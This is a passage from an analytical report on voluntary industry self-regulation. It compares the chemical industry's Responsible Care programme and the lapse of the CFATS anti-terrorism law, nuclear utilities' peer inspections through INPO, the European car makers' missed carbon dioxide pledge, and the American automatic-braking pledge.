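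In the researchers' example, neighbours or local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the programme's codes then becomes cheaper for Dow, so it is more likely to join. That pressure has no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners face such pressure elsewhere are cleaner or dirtier than similar plants, the programme is a plausible cause. This method doesn't work for a firm with only one plant, so for the full sample the researchers relied on other facts, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

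One study found that a company's membership in Responsible Care raised its plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Across all the plants studied, pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of reductions.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. It showed no significant average difference between members and non-members, with a likely range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The method also assumes that a firm's plants don't learn from one another. If Dow's engineers applied lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana, the results would combine the effects of the programme and that knowledge. Still,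 neither version showed that membership reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox's study.

The programme appears to have done much better at reducing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) again used instrumental variables and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large, though they estimated that it still saved $180 million a year.

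The difference may arise because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. A firm would then have good reason to follow the advice on preventing accidents even if nobody checked. The studies don't test this explanation.

### Why a weak programme can attract the dirtiest firms

The firms in Responsible Care in 1990 were larger and better known than the rest of the industry. They also worked in more polluting branches, and within those branches they polluted more than other firms of their size. King and Lenox had expected this, because firms with poor pollution records to hide benefit most from a code that nobody enforces.

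Two hypothetical firms lose money every year to lawsuits, inspections and boycotts. The dirty one loses 10 and the clean one loses 2. Membership makes either firm look responsible and halves its losses, and the dues are 2. The dirty firm joins because it would save 5, but the clean firm stays out because it would save only 1.

If the programme hires inspectors and admits only firms that have cleaned up, the dirty firm would have to spend 11 (9 to clean up and 2 in dues) to avoid losses of at most 10, so it stays out too. The clean firm still has no reason to pay 2 to save 1, unless customers or insurers begin to reward membership they can trust. Strict admission rules can therefore leave a programme with few members, which may be why a trade association that depends on dues is slow to adopt them.

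Companies can have more respectable reasons for joining. A dirty firm has the most to learn from its competitors' methods, and a company as prominent as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may join even if others free-ride.

The evidence that the weak rules attracted dirty firms is also more limited than it appears from the 1990 figures. Most of the firms in the programme in 1990 had joined the association before it had a code, so the code can't have attracted them. King and Lenox found little sign that firms joining later were dirtier than existing members, or that clean firms were leaving. A safer conclusion is that the association already had dirty members and the code gave them little reason to improve or leave.

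### Outside certification

In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by other members, which did not cover emissions or legal compliance. In 2002 it announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme "achieve its promise".

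The association also had to respond to changes in the law. By 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so a company that kept its original promises was mostly just obeying the law. If the association had hoped to forestall regulation, it did not succeed for long, although the rules might have come sooner or been stricter without the programme.

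Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited auditing firms visited both headquarters and plants. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found that certification had no discernible effect.

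In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison across 1,136 sites and found no significant effect on accidents either.

The scope of the audits may explain these results. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress, but the scheme did not require emissions to be below any particular level, so a company with modest goals could pass. King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation needs well-informed outsiders who can punish bad conduct. The new scheme did bring in outsiders, but only to check companies' procedures.

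Audits of this kind sometimes work. The association modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues single out two careful studies in which plants certified to that standard cut their emissions more than other plants did. Certification may also have come too late to make much difference to American chemical makers, because the law already required most of what they had promised.

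### A federal law on site security

After the attacks of September 2001, the association added security to its rules, and by October 2002 it had introduced a compulsory programme with outside verification, as the Duke Chronicle reported. But a trade association can bind only its members, so a terrorist looking for chemicals can still choose a site owned by a non-member.

The federal programme that followed covered both members and non-members. Congress first authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Any site that held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them, unless the law exempted that category of site. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, later ran the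 programme. It screened more than 40,000 sites and classed 3,200 as high-risk.

The owner of each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fencing, staff checks and incident reporting, and CISA had to approve the plan. The standards specified the results a plan must achieve, and owners chose the equipment. CISA also inspected sites and checked people with access to dangerous chemicals against the federal list of suspected terrorists.

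Companies wanted the government to check for terrorist ties because they couldn't do it themselves. Eric Byer, head of the National Association of Chemical Distributors, said in Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) that this was "not something we can do from a private-sector perspective". His association also valued the programme as a baseline for long-term spending on security, according to CleanLink's *NACD Applauds House Passage of CFATS Reauthorization*. A company deciding whether to pay for a better fence would like to know whether the rules will still require it in ten years.

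Firms that already followed the chemical association's code may have had another reason to want a law, though the industry's public statements don't mention it. A law would require competitors outside the association to pay for security too, which would reduce the risk of an attack that disgraced the whole industry.

### The lapse of 2023 and its aftermath

CFATS was never permanent. Congress had extended it four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the bill in the Senate on 26 July, shortly before senators left for the summer, and the programme lapsed on 28 July.

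Paul argued that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals". He also said that the programme duplicated other federal rules and that the cost of complying kept new firms out of the industry. He offered to let the extension through if Congress added his bill to prevent duplicate programmes.

His point about duplication had some support. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found that six had some requirements that overlapped with it. It also found possible gaps, because the law exempted certain sites from CFATS. His concern about new firms is plausible for companies that handle the most dangerous chemicals, but more than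 nine in ten of the sites that CISA screened never had to write a security plan.

The argument about incentives is weaker. A company has reason to protect its own plant, but it would bear only part of the harm if a thief used its chemicals to kill people elsewhere. Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, writes that CISA was carrying out about 160 inspections a month before the lapse and found security gaps in more than a third of them. Kelly Murray, who was in charge of chemical security at CISA and was urging Congress to restore the programme, does not say how serious the gaps were. Even so, inspectors found gaps at sites whose owners had both a commercial incentive and a legal duty to protect them.

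After the lapse, sites no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. CISA asked them to maintain existing measures and offered advice and visits on request, but it could no longer check staff against the watchlist. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies might keep their fences and cameras but stop paying trained people to monitor them, since the equipment was already in place and the staff were a continuing cost.

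Paul had predicted that "nobody will notice" when the standards expired, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. His prediction is hard to test, because the inspections and compulsory reports that would have shown a decline in security ended with the programme. Four months after the lapse, Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, that companies had decided on access for about 36,000 workers without a watchlist check, and that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed. The last two figures assume that vetting and inspections would have continued at their earlier rate, so they measure missed checks rather than how many companies let their security slip.

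She also argued that in those four months CISA would probably have caught someone with suspected terrorist ties. The vetting programme had identified just over ten such people in its lifetime, but she doesn't say how long that was, so her estimate is hard to judge.

Leaders of chemical trade associations continued to push for the law's revival, the trade news service 3E reported, but the programme had still not returned in 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. In the meantime, the chemical association's members have a private standard to meet, because its certified management system covers security. Companies that belong to no such scheme have no private or federal standard to meet.

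Voluntary co-operation with the government seems to have weakened too. In GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), some industry representatives said they had less contact with CISA about security weaknesses after it cut staff and they lost the experienced officials they used to deal with. The GAO recommended that CISA find ways for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily. That could restore a service companies cannot provide for themselves, but they would still be free not to use it.

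## Nuclear operators: an industry body that inspects its own members

American nuclear utilities pay a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect and grade every plant and report the results to the chief executives of all the utilities. The chemical companies in Responsible Care, by contrast, assessed themselves for more than a decade.

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when part of a reactor's core melted. The plant contained the damage, but the public reaction stopped the industry from expanding for more than 30 years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. The commission thought that neither voters nor the government would let nuclear plants operate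 if they had many accidents. A careful utility could therefore lose its plants because another utility was careless.

Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, had also made the utilities one another's insurers, and that they realised this only after Three Mile Island.

A presidential commission on the accident concluded that utilities needed to do more than meet federal rules. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities set up INPO.

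### How the inspections work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses nuclear plants, inspects them for breaches of its rules, and can fine a utility or order it to shut a reactor down. INPO has no legal power. Its standards are broader than the NRC's and deliberately higher, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), and each utility decides how to meet them. One standard in the 1980s called for managers to monitor work at the plant and use what they saw to improve it. INPO's teams watch people work because inspectors can't judge compliance with a standard like that from a checklist.

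In 2011 an INPO inspection team usually had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third had come from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO inspected each site every two years. It matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

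INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's president announced the grades at a yearly conference, in a private room with only the chief executives. About 40 per cent of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO named only the plants that got a 1.

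In the two-firm game, repeated competition could sustain a promise only if each firm could see what the other was doing. The meeting lets chief executives see what other firms are doing, although the public can't. They can also lend staff to a struggling plant.

A bad grade also makes insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement electricity. It sees the grades and charges the best plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and by 2011 none had left. But in 1991 GAO found that the insurers covering the industry's liability to others did not receive INPO's reports. The discount therefore rewarded utilities for protecting their own property, and only indirectly for protecting their neighbours.

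If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and then with its board. INPO can suspend a member that still refuses to act. It also promises to make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

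### Peach Bottom

INPO first tested these powers seriously at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and partly owned. The main record is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance. They told the company's top two executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and that the plant's managers expected headquarters to overrule them if they did. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He found the company's managers defensive, so he wrote again, sent a small team to check on progress, and met the top executives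 privately.

In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 over errors by four licensed operators, which the agency considered part of a pattern of inattention and complacency.

The company responded by drawing up an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986. It put the manager of its better-rated Limerick plant in charge of both sites, and hired six engineers from General Electric to work with the shifts and make the operators more professional. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

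The operators resented the engineers, who saw them neglecting their work and told the company's managers. When nothing changed, the engineers told the NRC. According to *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), NRC investigators confirmed that operators had sometimes slept on duty or left the control room area unattended. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut both reactors down.

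The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted this order. In his letter, Pate instead attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators, and his chronology doesn't mention sleeping before then. INPO had correctly identified bad management more than two years earlier but had not got the company to fix it. The commission also wrote that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom was still running more than a year after it received one.

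After the shutdown the company asked INPO to assemble a panel of industry advisers, but in August it sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with them. Pate told the board committee that month that the company's approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO inspected the plant again and gave it another 5. When INPO presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

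In December INPO insisted on seeing the interviews from the company's internal investigation. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and said operators had played video games and fought with paper balls and rubber bands. Pate concluded that the situation had been worse than the company's managers had told INPO.

Pate's letter to the board called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he blamed headquarters. The company had removed the plant manager, supervisors and operators from their jobs, while apparently nobody at headquarters had faced any consequences. He argued that moving the same executives to new positions would not help, and that hiring one outsider to lead them would not be enough. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. INPO could not punish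 the executives itself, but each of these parties could make their position harder.

Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after the criticisms had become public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Several other executives also lost their jobs. The case established INPO's reputation within the industry, but the reactors had already been shut for ten months when Austin resigned. It is hard to know whether a letter that stayed private, about a plant that was still running, would have achieved as much.

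The NRC later proposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The first reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the second until December. A utility might have accepted the risk of a fine alone, but few could ignore the risk of losing a plant for two years.

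### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water had leaked through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid that corroded the steel. The hole measured about four inches by five and was six inches deep, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Only the lid's thin stainless steel lining still held back the water at that spot.

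GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant delay shutting down for a crack inspection. NRC inspectors later found that evidence of corrosion dated back to at least 1998 and that the owner had missed several chances to spot it. INPO inspected plants about every two years, so at least one of its teams would normally have visited in that time.

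An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The task force blamed the owner, the NRC and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up relevant experience at other plants. That partly implicates INPO, because one of its main jobs is to tell every utility what has gone wrong elsewhere.

At Davis-Besse the regulator was as badly mistaken as the industry, whereas at Peach Bottom INPO saw the problem but could not make the company fix it. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Rapid Regulator Response* that on the same day in April 2002, the NRC reported how serious the damage at Davis-Besse was and announced that it rated the plant among the country's best. Inspectors borrowed from other utilities know where operators cut corners, but they may also share the industry's assumptions about which dangers are too unlikely to check for.

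### Whether INPO made plants safer

American plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. The oil spill commission reported in 2011 that they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) than in earlier decades, and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO's own figures in the NRC's 2026 report show that the typical plant can now deliver more than 93 per cent of its maximum output. But scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO admits that the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of serious events from their 2021 level.

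It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, whereas Responsible Care had some. Comparing the years before and after 1979 would also include the effects of everything else that changed after Three Mile Island.

The NRC changed its own inspections in the same period, partly because of INPO. In 1981 it sent special teams to assess how ten plants were managed. It then cut these assessments to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar ones, which NRC staff told GAO were more thorough. So INPO replaced some federal oversight as well as adding to it. In the mid-1980s equipment failed at Davis-Besse, although one of the NRC's teams had visited in 1984. The NRC then switched to detailed inspections of individual safety systems, from their design to their testing. Fewer failures in later years could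 be due to those inspections, INPO, or both.

Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports an INPO executive's statement that recovering from even a very simple scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, costs about $10 million. It also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's influence and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The study is some evidence that INPO helped, but its findings depend on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO. Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant can run well for years while its reactor vessel corrodes.

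Joseph Rees makes the best-known case for INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He argues that Three Mile Island turned isolated companies into a community. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the utilities recognised that unsafe members threatened them all, and developed what he calls an industrial morality, a shared sense of how a responsible operator behaves. On this account, executives improve their plants largely because they must answer to people whose opinion matters to them.

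The Peach Bottom case supports part of this explanation. When the company wanted to blame the operators, other nuclear professionals insisted that the executives were at fault. But the executives had resisted criticism from those same professionals for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, so peer pressure alone was not enough.

### Secrecy

INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports, so the public cannot tell whether a nearby plant has a 1 or a 4, or whether INPO grades too generously. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

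INPO's confidentiality can also limit what the regulator tells the public. The NRC publishes notices about safety problems that may affect several plants. GAO found that over two years the NRC had dropped about 12 such notices because INPO had already warned the utilities. In 1990, for example, NRC staff drafted a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, then abandoned it when INPO sent out a confidential report. The utilities got the warning, but the public did not learn that the problem might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO had done.

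INPO argues that people speak frankly to inspectors only if their answers stay private. It told GAO that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and aim only to satisfy the rules. This is plausible, since INPO asks plants to expose weaknesses that break no law. But Philadelphia Electric was defensive for years even though INPO's criticism was private, and its managers withheld information from INPO.

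As a compromise, INPO could keep the interviews confidential and publish the grades. Utilities might then press INPO for better grades, as banks did with the credit-rating agencies. But residents, investors and state officials could press a badly run plant to improve before the NRC had to close it.

### The conditions that made it work

The industry is small enough for its leaders to know one another. In 2011, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 fixed sites, using a small number of designs. Their chief executives could meet in one room, which would have been harder for the leaders of the roughly 180 companies that founded Responsible Care.

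For INPO's first years, utilities were also mostly local monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia to run a reactor better. Oil companies compete, and the Oil & Gas Journal noted that they would worry more about competition law and about revealing trade secrets to inspectors. Some nuclear utilities now compete too. INPO forbids them to use its information to gain an advantage and reports that they still value sharing it. Established co-operation can evidently survive some competition, but that doesn't show that competitors would have set up such a system.

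The utilities also shared the consequences of an accident. They kept inspection separate from lobbying, and INPO does not promote nuclear power to the public or lawmakers. By contrast, the oil industry's main trade association both writes safety standards and lobbies against regulation. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the association's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

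Finally, INPO works alongside a regulator that can close a plant. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

Some of these conditions are now weakening. New companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build small reactors, and several are reluctant to join INPO. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Many of these companies are years from producing electricity and may still join, especially if insurers expect it.

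The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and says that INPO's checks are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO's thorough inspections did not get the problems at Peach Bottom fixed until the NRC had closed the plant, which it did because someone told its inspectors what was happening in the control room.

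## Car makers: a missed pledge on carbon dioxide and a kept pledge on automatic braking

INPO's grades showed every chief executive in the nuclear industry which plant was falling short. European car makers, by contrast, set only a group target when they promised in 1998 to cut carbon dioxide emissions, with no targets for individual companies, and the group missed it. Twenty car makers later promised that each would fit automatic brakes to nearly all the vehicles it made for the American market. All twenty did so, but most of them then fought a law that required better brakes.

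### A shared target for carbon dioxide

In 1995 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, drew up a strategy to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. The average new car then emitted 186 grams per kilometre. The EU wanted to cut this to 120 grams by 2010, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The strategy combined promises from the industry with fuel-economy information for buyers and taxes that favoured efficient cars.

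The European car makers' association, ACEA, promised in 1998 that new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a cut of about a quarter. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009. The European Commission (1998) noted with approval that ACEA's pledge had a clearly quantified objective.

By 2004 the average had fallen to 163 grams, according to EUbusiness. Nine of the thirteen years from 1995 to 2008 had passed, and the industry had made half the cut needed to reach 140 grams. To finish on time, it had to cut nearly 6 grams a year, up from about 2.6. The 2008 average was 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), 13.5 grams above the target.

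The shortfall is slightly smaller by the method the Commission used in earlier years to judge the makers' progress. The official test had changed since the pledge, so the Commission took 0.7 per cent off the results to compensate. The same deduction would lower the 2008 average to 152.4 grams. That average also includes Japanese and Korean cars, whose makers had another year to meet their pledge.

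All these figures come from a standard laboratory test. A maker can tune a car to do well in the test, so that its reported emissions fall by more than its emissions on the road. If makers got better at this over the years, emissions on the road fell by less than the 32.5 grams recorded between 1995 and 2008.

New cars also became significantly bigger and more powerful between 1995 and 2004. Car makers probably used some of the improvement in engines to move heavier cars faster, which customers would pay for, instead of to lower emissions.

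### Why each maker could rely on the others

CORDIS's *Curb pollution from cars says Commission* records that the Commission's recommendation to ACEA called on its members to reach 140 grams "collectively". Suppose ten makers sell equal numbers of cars, all averaging 160 grams. If one maker pays to redesign its engines and gets down to 150, the industry average used in the pledge falls by only 1 gram, to 159.

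If the other nine makers get down to 137 grams, the industry meets its target with an average of 139.3, even though the tenth still sells cars that emit 160. The tenth shares the credit without spending anything. This is the free-rider problem again, and each maker's incentives resemble those in the two-firm game. If the industry misses its target, it is unclear which company to blame, since no company had promised a figure of its own.

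A decision in 2000 set up an official scheme to check whether makers were meeting their commitments, according to IEEP's *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022), so a lack of measurement cannot explain the failure. Officials could use the scheme to see that the industry was behind, but the pledge set no individual targets to which they could hold slow makers.

In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose legislation by mid-2008 at the latest, aiming to reach 120 grams by 2012 (European Parliament, 2007). The EU adopted a regulation in 2009 that replaced the makers' promises with binding limits. Before that law, Corporate Europe Observatory had accused the industry of delaying and weakening reduction targets throughout.

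The European Parliament reports that a later Commission review found the old strategy had only partly achieved its objectives, but that emissions had fallen significantly, especially in 2008 and 2009. The timing suggests that the coming law had some effect, because makers had known about it since early 2007. But the recession may also have led people to buy smaller cars, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

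It is also hard to say whether the pledge did more good than harm. It may have produced some reductions that would not otherwise have happened if the EU could not have passed a law in 1998. But if a law was possible, the car makers gained about ten years without binding limits in return for a promise they didn't keep.

### Automatic braking, maker by maker

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect when a vehicle is about to hit something. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. It is especially useful against rear-end crashes, where drivers often brake too gently or not at all.

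Ten car makers promised in September 2015 to make automatic braking standard in the United States, and ten more joined in March 2016. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. The twenty makers represented more than 99 per cent of the American market, according to IIHS (2016).

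Each maker promised to fit the system to at least 95 per cent of its cars and light trucks with a weight rating of up to 8,500 pounds in the production year that began on 1 September 2022. Makers had two more years for vehicles with manual gearboxes and three more for heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds.

The system did not have to do much to qualify. It had to slow the vehicle by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, which IIHS ran at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 therefore passed. The driver's warning also had to meet some federal timing requirements. No test involved pedestrians or highway speeds, and car makers themselves attested that their systems qualified.

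IIHS published every maker's progress each year, in reports such as *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The table shows when each maker first reached 95 per cent.

| Production year ending in August | Makers that first reached 95 per cent | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
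| 2019 | Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Volvo | 4 |
| 2020 | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen | 10 |
| 2021 | Ford, Honda | 12 |
| 2022 | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis | 15 |
| 2023 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche | 20 |

Some laggards caught up very late. General Motors fitted automatic braking to 29 per cent of its vehicles in 2019, then to 47, 58 and 73 per cent in the next three years, and to 98 per cent in the deadline year. Fiat Chrysler went from 14 per cent in 2020 to 96 per cent two years later, when it was part of Stellantis.

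Jaguar Land Rover had the lowest score, zero in 2020, because it had not yet reported that its automatic braking system met the pledge's requirements. The score is partly misleading, since the system was standard on all its models for 2021.

### What probably helped makers keep the braking pledge

The braking pledge gave every company its own number, which anyone could look up. In 2020 IIHS named the five makers that had equipped fewer than half their vehicles. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation that helped to monitor the pledge, singled out Fiat Chrysler and said it must explain exactly how it would catch up. It is harder to criticise one company in this way when the only target is an average for a whole continent.

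Makers also had commercial reasons to comply. IIHS and Consumer Reports both rewarded automatic braking in their new-car ratings. By 2020 Consumer Reports saw signs that makers expected customers to want the system as standard on any new car. Four makers had already passed 95 per cent by August 2019, four years before the deadline year ended, and might have done so without the pledge.

The braking pledge was probably easier to keep in other ways too. Makers had to fit a device that several of them already sold, whereas to meet the carbon dioxide pledge they had to change engines or sell smaller cars while buyers were choosing bigger ones. The two cases therefore can't show how much of the difference came from individual targets and how much from lower costs.

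Averaging was a problem even in the braking pledge. A maker could count its heavy pickups and vans together with its lighter vehicles, with no separate target for the heavy ones. General Motors met the combined threshold in 2023 although only 6 per cent of its heavy vehicles had automatic braking, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Ford had equipped 78 per cent of its heavy vehicles.

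Stellantis was the last to meet the combined target. It equipped 47 per cent of its heavy vehicles with automatic braking in 2023 and all of them in the year to August 2026, which completed the pledge, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on its own research finding that warning and braking systems together cut rear-end crashes by half. These numbers are forecasts, which IIHS repeated unchanged in 2020, 2022 and 2023. They also depend on how quickly car makers would have fitted automatic braking without the pledge. As with INPO, there are hardly any non-members to compare with the members.

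### A modest pledge in place of a rule

In January 2016, between the two rounds of signing, three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA to require automatic braking. They later sued the agency for ignoring the petition. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, said "voluntary standards don't work", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*.

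NHTSA refused the petition in January 2017. The agency said it had already taken significant steps to encourage makers to install the technology while leaving room for innovation, according to Justia's *Department of Transportation January 25, 2017* (2017). The trade report *NHTSA no need to mandate automatic emergency braking* tied the refusal directly to the twenty makers' promise.

This looks like an attempt to forestall regulation, and it fits experiments by Malhotra and colleagues in which even a modest programme sharply reduced support for regulation if every company joined. But NHTSA had helped negotiate the pledge because it thought a rule would take longer. It estimated that the agreement would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could, according to MotorWeek's *20 Automakers Commit to make Automatic Emergency Braking Standard on New Vehicles*.

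Claybrook was wrong about whether makers would install the brakes, but she had a better case about their quality, because the pledge's test soon became too easy. By 2022 most makers' standard systems earned a higher rating than the pledge required, and IIHS said the test no longer distinguished good systems from mediocre ones. Research had also shown that most systems for detecting pedestrians worked badly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common.

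### The 2024 rule and the lawsuit

Congress passed an infrastructure law in November 2021 that required NHTSA to write a binding rule on automatic braking. Twelve of the twenty makers had met the pledge's main target by then. NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 and gave most makers until September 2029 to comply.

The rule requires much more than the pledge did. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead of it at speeds of up to 62 mph, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The brakes must also engage at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs about six times as much distance to stop from 62 mph as from 25 mph, and its sensors must recognise a hazard much further ahead.

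NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. IIHS had credited the pledge with preventing 20,000 injuries over several years. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, partly because few cars on the road had the equipment in the pledge's early years, but they suggest that the rule would prevent many deaths and injuries that the pledge did not.

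The industry's main lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. So did Toyota and Volkswagen, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Both companies had met the modest pledge well ahead of its deadline, but that did not lead them to support a demanding law. In November 2024 the agency made some changes but left the rule largely as it was.

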